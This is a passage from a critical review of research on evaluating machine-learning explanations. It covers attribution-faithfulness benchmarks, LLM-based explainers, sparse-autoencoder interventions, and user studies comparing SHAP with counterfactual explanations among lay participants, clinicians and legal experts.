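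The simplest of the five methods, Input × Gradient, multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the score with respect to that feature. Katakam's AGOP-IxG does much the same but filters the slopes first. It uses the training data to find the directions in which the score is most sensitive overall, then strengthens those and discards the weakest. The other methods are LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, the approximate version of SHAP for neural networks.

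The table gives averages over four runs. The rank correlation compares a method's ranking of the features with the correct one, and the noise share is the proportion of the attribution that goes to irrelevant features. Random attributions would have a correlation of about 0 and a noise share of at least 0.70.

| Method | Linear: correlation | Linear: noise share | Sparse: correlation | Sparse: noise share | Interaction: correlation | Interaction: noise share |
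|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

SHAP ranked the features about as well as AGOP-IxG on the sparse data and came second on the interaction data. Its weakness was the share of total attribution it gave to noise features, which reached half on the interaction data. LIME's linear formulas did well on the linear data and badly on the other datasets.

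The correlations understate how well the methods did, because most of the 20 features tie at exactly zero in the correct answer, and a method that gives them tiny unequal values gets a lower correlation. Such a method cannot score above about 0.76 on the linear data, or above 0.52 to 0.62 on the sparse data, depending on the class. AGOP-IxG and SHAP were therefore fairly close to the maximum on the sparse data.

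AGOP-IxG had the best correlation and noise share on all three datasets. But LIME was better at picking out the five relevant features in the linear data (92% against 90%), and SHAP matched AGOP-IxG on that measure in the sparse data. Katakam also ran ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, on two real datasets. Integrated Gradients did best on census incomes, where AGOP-IxG came last of the five methods, and LIME did best on credit card defaults, where AGOP-IxG came third. The differences were too small to matter in practice.

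The artificial tests may not measure faithfulness to the network. On the sparse and interaction data, the networks fitted every training label, including those changed by random noise. They probably used irrelevant features to do this, so an explanation that credits those features may be correct. AGOP-IxG gives less weight to sensitivities that are weak across the training data, so it may look better partly because it hides what the network learned by accident.

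The benchmark also calculates the correct answer differently from SHAP. For the sparse and interaction data, it multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the true formula with respect to that feature. If the score is x₀x₁ + x₂ and all three features equal 1, the benchmark gives them equal importance. If the features are also independent and average zero, the exact SHAP values for the true formula are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, because SHAP splits the product between x₀ and x₁. SHAP would therefore lose points even if the network had learned the formula perfectly.

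Other benchmark designers would not accept Katakam's answers. A feature that adds the same amount to all three class scores cannot affect which class the model predicts. Katakam's linear formula would still rate it as important, because the formula uses only one class's score. XAI-Units includes a network with this kind of feature and penalises methods that rate it as important.

### Models that have lost a feature

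People increasingly ask a language model to explain a predictive model. The language model runs tools such as SHAP and puts the results into words. But it has already learned from its training data that glucose predicts diabetes, so it may describe a diabetes model correctly without examining it.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tested for this by retraining three models without their most important features. They removed glucose from a diabetes model, the number of prior crimes from a reoffending model, and the loan amount from a credit model. Because its background knowledge had not changed, the language model still cited features that the retrained models could not use.

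The researchers did more than count how often an explanation mentioned the missing feature. They had a language model turn each explanation into five predictions about how particular changes to a case would move the predicted probability, then ran the predictive model to check them. Guessing would score about 0.5. FAX, the researchers' own system, tests the claims in its draft by querying the predictive model before it answers.

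| System | Original models | Models without their top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Tool outputs without a language model | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| TalkToModel, an earlier conversational system | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Fixed sequence of steps, no checking | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| FAX | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The language model without tools scored best on the original models, although it had never examined them, and worst on the retrained ones. This is good evidence that an explanation can pass a faithfulness test through general knowledge alone.

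The size of the fall is uncertain. The paper's tables give 0.60 for the retrained models, but its text gives 0.68. Almost all of the fall came from the reoffending model, and the score on the diabetes model rose after glucose was removed. Each dataset had only 12 questions. The scoring was also lenient on the error the test was meant to catch, because a prediction about a change that had almost no effect earned half a point. A false claim about the missing feature might therefore lose no more points than a guess.

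Kim and colleagues also planted preferences in models by training three programs to play Crafter, a survival game. They rewarded one for finding diamonds, another for hoarding items and the third for not attacking monsters. General knowledge of the game is not enough to tell which program is playing. Of the predictions drawn from FAX's explanations, 46% were correct, compared with 17% for the same system without its checking step. The figure was 18% when the language model reconsidered its draft without running any tests.

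FAX had an advantage because it had already discarded claims that failed a check similar to the one used for scoring. It also made more queries to the game-playing programs than the other systems did. Even so, the comparison with reconsideration alone suggests that a language model cannot make an explanation faithful just by rereading it.

### Interventions inside a language model

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers that is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. A researcher can strengthen or remove one feature, convert the result back into a list of numbers the language model can use, and see how the model's output changes.

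Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP and other methods using GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a dictionary of 32,768 features. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use the features to predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They then used SHAP and the other methods to explain the probes' scores. Finally, they strengthened each of 116 features in turn and measured how far GPT-2's next-word prediction shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

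The table shows how well each method's values correlated with the size of these shifts and with their direction. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Probe | Method | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
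| Neural network | Gradient × distance from average | 0.20 | −0.03 |

SHAP gave some indication of which features affected GPT-2's output, but none of whether they made it more positive or negative. The linear probe's weights indicated the direction much better, even though reading them requires no explanation method.

However, the comparison of directions is unfair to SHAP. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, this average equals the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in 100 reference sentences. Both sets were random samples from the same collection, so the means differ mostly by chance, and the average is as likely to have the opposite sign to the weight as the same sign. The averages would therefore have been little evidence of direction even if the probe had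 matched GPT-2 perfectly.

SHAP values for individual sentences avoid this problem. For 100 sentences, the researchers removed features one at a time and compared the effects with that sentence's SHAP values. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. Both correlations are weak, though higher than those for the averages.

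The probe may explain some of the remaining mismatch. SHAP was applied to the probe, while the interventions changed GPT-2, which may not use the features in the same way. SHAP values can therefore be exactly right about a probe and still be a poor guide to the language model. The researchers chose this comparison deliberately, because such explanations are supposed to be about the language model.

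The results also show why agreement between methods is poor evidence of faithfulness. On the neural network probe, SHAP and the two gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more strongly than with the measured effects. On the linear probe, all three methods are mathematically identical, so their perfect agreement confirmed only that the software worked.

In a further test, the researchers edited sentences by either deleting the only emotional word or adding a phrase such as "it was wonderful", so they knew where the change in sentiment came from. They then checked whether SHAP gave larger values to the features that the edit had changed than to other features. It did so 79% of the time for added phrases but only 52% of the time for deletions, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The added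 phrases also came at the end of the sentence, where the researchers read the features, so those changes may have been easier to detect.

These results all come from one small model, one layer and one task. When the researchers repeated the analysis with random sets of 20 features, no result stayed significant after correction.

### Concepts in texts

Someone who wants to know whether a hiring model favours men needs to learn the effect of gender, not of individual words. Testing an explanation of a concept's effect requires pairs of texts that differ only in that concept.

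In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing the opinion of the food, service, noise or ambiance and keeping everything else the same. This produced a collection of 15,089 texts. Running a model on both versions of a review shows how the changed aspect affects its output, and the researchers compared this effect with the one each explanation method predicted.

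Most methods did worse than a simple baseline, which looked for another real review with the desired combination of verdicts and used the model's output for that review. ConceptSHAP, which adapts Shapley values to concepts, was one of them. It was at a disadvantage because, unlike the baseline, it had no information about whether a verdict was changing from bad to good or just disappearing from the review.

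Later work applies the same idea to language models' explanations of their own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures how much each concept in a question affects a model's answer and compares this with how often the concept appears in the model's explanations.

Human edits are expensive, and a writer who changes one concept may not know what else should change with it. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates texts from artificial worlds with known causal equations. The texts are job applications, interviews with nurses about violence at work, and descriptions of symptoms. In the job applications, for example, gender affects education and work experience. To change an applicant's gender, the researchers keep the chance factors fixed, recalculate everything that depends on gender and have GPT-4o write the new text. Causal recourse uses the same steps to predict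 the effect of a pay rise.

The change of method reversed an earlier result. On the restaurant reviews, counterfactual texts written by a language model had predicted effects better than matching, which looks for a similar existing text with the desired concept. In the new tests, matching did better. Its best version put two effects in the right order 74% of the time, compared with 49% for the language model's counterfactuals, about the same as guessing. Toker and colleagues think language models are good at imitating human edits, which helped when human edits were the standard. An existing text from the artificial world already reflects how its concepts depend on one another, while a language model rewriting a text has to infer those dependencies.

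The researchers tested ConceptSHAP only on overall importance. In each of the two examples they list, it found one of the three most important concepts, while the best matching method found two in one example and all three in the other.

The same data show how far a model can depart from the process behind its data. In the interviews with nurses, the researchers measured how much changing the gender shifted the outcome probabilities in total. The true shift was 1.27. It was 1.19 for DeBERTa, a language model they had trained on the interviews, but only 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Llama 3.1, which had no such training. An explanation that correctly described the effect of gender in the data would therefore greatly overstate its effect on Llama's predictions.

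## What people learn from each kind of explanation

An explanation can accurately describe a model and still mislead its reader. For example, an applicant might take an exact SHAP value for her balance as a forecast of how a larger balance would change her result. Checking explanations against the model cannot reveal such mistakes, so researchers also test explanations on people.

### What a test with people can measure

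Some experiments measure simulatability, which is how well people can predict what a model will do. Others measure whether people make better decisions with the model's help, and many record only how much participants say they understand or trust the model.

Only simulatability is relevant to faithfulness, because it compares what people believe about the model with what the model does. An explanation can improve people's decisions or convince them without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's examples show.

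Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two tests of simulatability. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of the case. The second test is closer to measuring what a refused applicant needs to know, which is how changes to the application would affect the decision.

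Even simulatability is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. Suppose people who see no explanation predict 80% of a bank's decisions correctly, because they already know that banks favor applicants with high incomes, and people who see explanations predict 85%. Only the extra 5 percentage points can be due to the explanations. If the explanations don't improve people's predictions, they may still be true but too hard to use. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictions must come from people or from language models acting as judges.

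Explanations can also give the answer away, because anyone who has a new case's SHAP values and the average score can add them up to get the model's score without learning anything about how the model works. One remedy is to show people explanations only during training. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an earlier study that did this with 16 training examples. None of the five kinds of explanation it tested clearly helped people predict how a model would classify new texts.

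Hase and Bansal had better results with tabular data, where LIME improved performance on both tests. They also found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them with counterfactual simulation. Studies of language models now use the same tests. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, uses counterfactual simulation to evaluate feature attributions put into words.

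### Counterfactual and "because" sentences

Developers of counterfactual methods often argue that people find such explanations natural, but few have tested this. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users.

Their own experiment had 127 participants and a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five facts, such as the person's weight and the units of alcohol they drank. In the training phase, participants guessed the app's verdict on a series of people and then saw the right answer. One group also saw counterfactual sentences, for example that John, who drank 5 units, would have been under the limit with only 3. Another saw what the researchers call causal explanations, such as "John was over the limit because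 he drank 5 units", although these involve no causal model. A control group saw only the verdict in words.

All the participants then predicted the app's verdicts on new people, without explanations or feedback. Those who had seen counterfactuals were more accurate than the control group, but no more accurate than those who had seen "because" sentences. Yet the counterfactual group reported more satisfaction and trust than the "because" group. Participants also understood explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, more easily than those about quantities, such as body weight.

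Celar and Byrne (2023) followed this up with four experiments in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*. They added an unfamiliar subject, the safety of chemicals, and asked participants to rate each explanation as they read it. In the first experiment, 177 people studied 16 cases and then predicted the system's decisions on 16 others. Again, participants judged counterfactuals more helpful than "because" sentences but predicted no more accurately with them.

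In the second experiment, participants made their own decisions instead of predicting the system's, and those who had seen counterfactuals were more accurate. This is evidence that counterfactuals can help, but it is hard to interpret. The system's decisions were all correct in both experiments, so asking whether a person was over the limit had the same right answer as asking what the system would decide. Yet the benefit appeared only when participants were asked the first question.

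The other two experiments used a system whose decisions and explanations were incorrect. People had been more accurate about alcohol than about chemicals when the system was right, but they were less accurate about alcohol when it was wrong. They were probably relying on what they already knew, which helps when a system agrees with common sense and hurts when it doesn't. Any explanation can therefore look informative in an experiment that pairs a familiar subject with a sensible model.

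Both studies compared two kinds of sentence that each named one feature. Neither included SHAP, and their results don't show whether a counterfactual teaches people more than a list of attributions does.

### SHAP, single counterfactuals and ranges

A more direct comparison comes from Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. They recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a random forest that used ten features. Each participant was in one of four groups:

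- The control group saw no explanations.
- The second group saw SHAP values.
- The third saw a single counterfactual, meaning one set of changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000.
- The fourth saw an interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each feature instead of one value.

The applicant that Günther and colleagues describe was given a single counterfactual, so she could only assume that a balance above her target would also work. A range would show her which higher balances work.

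In the first 20 trials, participants saw a house's features, the model's prediction and, in some groups, an explanation. They then estimated the true price. The table shows how each group's error differed from the control group's, in standard deviations of a transformed error measure. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect.

| Explanation | Difference in error | p-value |
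|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Single counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

Only interval explanations produced a statistically significant improvement, and it was small. Röber and colleagues write that their results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations", but they also report no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation. The two kinds of counterfactual differ by just 0.04 standard deviations.

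In the next 20 trials, participants saw only the house's features and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. This was the study's test of simulatability, and the four groups did not differ significantly.

The last 30 trials measured demonstrated trust, meaning trust shown by what people do rather than what they report. Participants chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the model do it, and accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the control group, but the other two groups did not. The coefficient of 3.989 implies that, for otherwise similar people, the odds of choosing the model were about 54 times as high in the interval group as in the control group. This effect is surprisingly large compared with the small effect on accuracy, and it disappeared in trials that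 hid three of the ten features.

Röber and colleagues treat accuracy in the first 20 trials as a measure of how well participants understood the model. But participants could see the model's prediction, and in the last part of the study their own estimates tended to be worse than the model's. Anyone who moved their estimates closer to the prediction would probably have become more accurate without understanding the model. If the ranges made people trust the model more, that could explain both significant results, and it would fit the finding that simulatability did not improve.

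The task may also have been too demanding for an online study. Participants took about 25 minutes on average to fill in a survey and complete 70 trials, which leaves at most 22 seconds per house. But the study handled display format better than most. It randomly presented each kind of explanation as sentences, a table or a picture, and accounting for format did not change the main results.

### Why a loan study found counterfactuals harder

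*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared SHAP with counterfactuals in a lending task. The 288 participants were recruited online and had little experience with loans. They practised on eight loan applications and then accepted or rejected eight more. One group decided without AI help, and another saw a random forest's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: a bar chart of SHAP values, three counterfactual applications from DiCE, three similar past applications, or a rule.

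Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the statement "The AI explanation provided was easy to understand" on a five-point scale. The ratings differed between the four kinds of explanation (p = 0.019), but the only significant pairwise difference was that counterfactuals scored lower than SHAP (z = −3.018, p = 0.0152 after correction for multiple comparisons). The description of counterfactuals as less understandable is based on these ratings of perceived ease. The study did not test whether participants learned less about the model from counterfactuals.

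Counterfactuals raised the odds of a correct decision by about 48%, and SHAP by about 40%. Neither result (p = 0.0149 and 0.0349) met the significance threshold of 0.01, which Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses. They nevertheless write in their abstract that counterfactuals "enhanced overall accuracy".

A later analysis, not planned in advance, suggests that any benefit came from applications on which the model was wrong. The coefficients imply that counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision on those applications and made almost no difference when the model was right. If so, counterfactuals helped people resist bad advice. But only three of the eight applications had wrong recommendations, and everyone saw the same eight, so this may not be true of other loans.

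The low rating for ease does not contradict the experiments by Byrne and her colleagues, which tested different things. Warren and colleagues measured participants' predictions, and when they asked about satisfaction, they compared counterfactuals with "because" sentences rather than with SHAP. Their counterfactuals were also much simpler, each a single sentence about one feature, while Cau and Spano's participants had to compare an application with three altered versions, each with 11 features.

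Display format is probably not the whole explanation, because the group that saw similar past applications had a nearly identical table, and its ratings were not significantly lower than those for SHAP. Celar and Byrne suggest the ratings also differ because a counterfactual makes people keep two possibilities in mind, the actual case and the imagined one. This gives them more information but takes more effort.

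Cau and Spano cite a 2025 study by Xuan and colleagues in which the explanations people found easy to understand were also more misleading. Warren and colleagues describe a similar problem with an app that advised on insulin doses. People shown rules contrasting one dose with another felt that they understood the system better, but they could not predict it any better, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

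Expertise may matter too. Wang and Yin compared attributions, counterfactuals and similar cases in a 2022 experiment on predicting reoffending. Attributions met more of the researchers' criteria for a good explanation when people knew something about the subject.

### Tests with professionals

Experts can check an explanation against their own judgement, but they are expensive to recruit. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) measured the speed and accuracy of three professional fraud analysts as they reviewed real transactions for which a fraud model's predictions were uncertain. The analysts saw explanations from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree models.

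A follow-up with three analysts, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), compared these explanations with the model's score alone. It was also designed to test whether an improvised explanation method would be worse than the established ones. This is useful because a list of six features might help an analyst by drawing attention to suspicious details, even if the model didn't use them. Neither study tested counterfactuals, and three analysts are too few to represent their profession, however many transactions they review.

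Two 2026 studies of clinicians compared attributions with counterfactuals, and the clinicians preferred attributions in both. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a neural network that warns when a hospital patient is likely to get worse. Each participant saw three kinds of explanation for five patients: attributions from Integrated Gradients, rules from Anchors, and counterfactuals. The ratings in the table run from −2 to +2.

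| Explanation | Increased trust in the model | Increased understanding of the model | Was easy to understand | Positive comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 15 of 24 |
| Counterfactuals | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 4 of 23 |
| Rules | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 5 of 25 |

In these ratings, attributions scored only about a fifth of a point higher than counterfactuals, though the difference was statistically significant. When participants rated each kind of explanation in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant.

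Clinicians also changed their own ranking of a patient's most important features more often after seeing attributions. This may be partly because the attribution charts often contained more information, since they showed every feature from the other two explanations plus the top five attributions. None of the measures tested whether clinicians' beliefs about the network were correct.

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German clinicians, most of them cardiologists, about a prototype that predicts when heart failure is about to worsen. They showed each clinician SHAP values, counterfactuals and a rule for the same patient, and twelve of the clinicians ranked SHAP first.

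The reasons the clinicians gave have little to do with faithfulness. Ten praised the visual presentation, and ten said that the explanation agreed with their own clinical judgement. One cardiologist liked seeing a particular blood marker at the top because they would have guessed the same. These reasons concern plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. If the model had learned something medically wrong, clinicians judging this way would have rated an accurate explanation lower.

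SHAP also confused the most people. Seven of the 15 misunderstood or were unsure about some part of it, compared with six for counterfactuals and four for the rule. Some did not know what a SHAP value was until the interviewer explained it, and some mistook the alternative counterfactuals for successive steps. The SHAP values appeared as coloured bars, the counterfactuals as a table of numbers and the rule as text, so the ranking may partly reflect a preference for charts.

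### What legal experts thought of the explanations

A customer who wants to contest a loan refusal needs to know what to challenge. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts on European data protection law whether existing explanations would help. Nine experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser and completed a questionnaire about explanations of a random forest's loan refusals. The researchers also held six follow-up interviews.

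Every expert saw a SHAP plot of the model as a whole. One suspected that it was misleading, because moving money from a savings account to a current account would not make approval more likely. The expert seems to have read each account's importance as a prediction of what would happen if its balance changed, a reading that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows to be unreliable.

Eight experts also judged SHAP values for individual refusals. Two said the values could be misleading, and several found the plots confusing and would have preferred plain text. The experts were evenly divided on whether the values would help a customer contest a decision. One thought customers would at least "know where to further inquire", and could contest a decision without understanding the explanation. This is a modest but realistic use for attributions. Someone who learns that overdue debts counted heavily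 against her can check whether the debts are hers, even if she doesn't know how the model combined them with other factors.

Six experts judged counterfactuals from DiCE, and a small majority thought these would help a customer contest a refusal. They liked that customers could check whether the bank had entered their data correctly and learn how to improve their chances. But most thought the average customer would find the counterfactuals unclear, and one could not see how they would help anyone detect discrimination. The experts considered both methods inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair.

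The study had so few participants that a small majority may be a difference of one or two people. It is more useful for identifying problems than for ranking methods. It also records what lawyers expect customers to understand, which may differ from what customers do understand.

### Which counterfactuals people prefer

Programs that search for counterfactuals usually look for the nearest one, on the assumption that people want to change as little as possible. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 20 online participants. In each of 20 situations, participants imagined being refused a loan and chose between two sets of changes that would get it approved. They chose the nearer option only 63.81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

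This does not mean that people prefer the nearest counterfactual 64% of the time in general. Choudhury and colleagues used two measures of distance and included only pairs on which these disagreed. Ordinary proximity adds up the changes after dividing each one by the feature's range. Weighted proximity also multiplies each change by a number for how hard it is to make:

weighted proximity = Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

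Suppose an applicant can either earn $10,000 more or borrow $6,000 less, and incomes span a range of $100,000 and loans a range of $50,000. Dividing each change by its range gives unweighted distances of 0.10 for income and 0.12 for the loan, so earning more is the nearer option. If she finds her income three times as hard to change as her loan, the weighted distances are 0.30 and 0.12, and borrowing less is nearer.

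In this first test, the researchers chose one set of weights for everybody, and participants mostly rejected the options those weights favoured because their preferences differed. One commented that they would rather have moved from a private to a government job than borrow less, while others considered the loan amount the easiest thing to change.

The researchers then interviewed 41 people twice. They used 25 choices from the first interview to estimate each person's own weights, and in the second they offered pairs on which these weights disagreed with ordinary proximity. People chose the option their weights favoured 80.2% of the time. Ordinary proximity therefore matched only about 20% of their choices, compared with 64% in the first test, which shows how much such figures depend on the selection of pairs.

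Many participants also refused to consider changes beyond a certain limit. One ruled out any credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments, and another could not imagine a raise of more than 20% without changing jobs. Rounding the numbers made no difference. Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and the personal weights into a model that correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices, but those choices came from the same interviews that had inspired the model.

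All these choices were hypothetical, and the simulated lender considered only five features. Every option would have secured the loan, so people were choosing between explanations that were equally true of the model. A lender could follow their preferences without making its explanations less faithful, provided it asked applicants what they could change.
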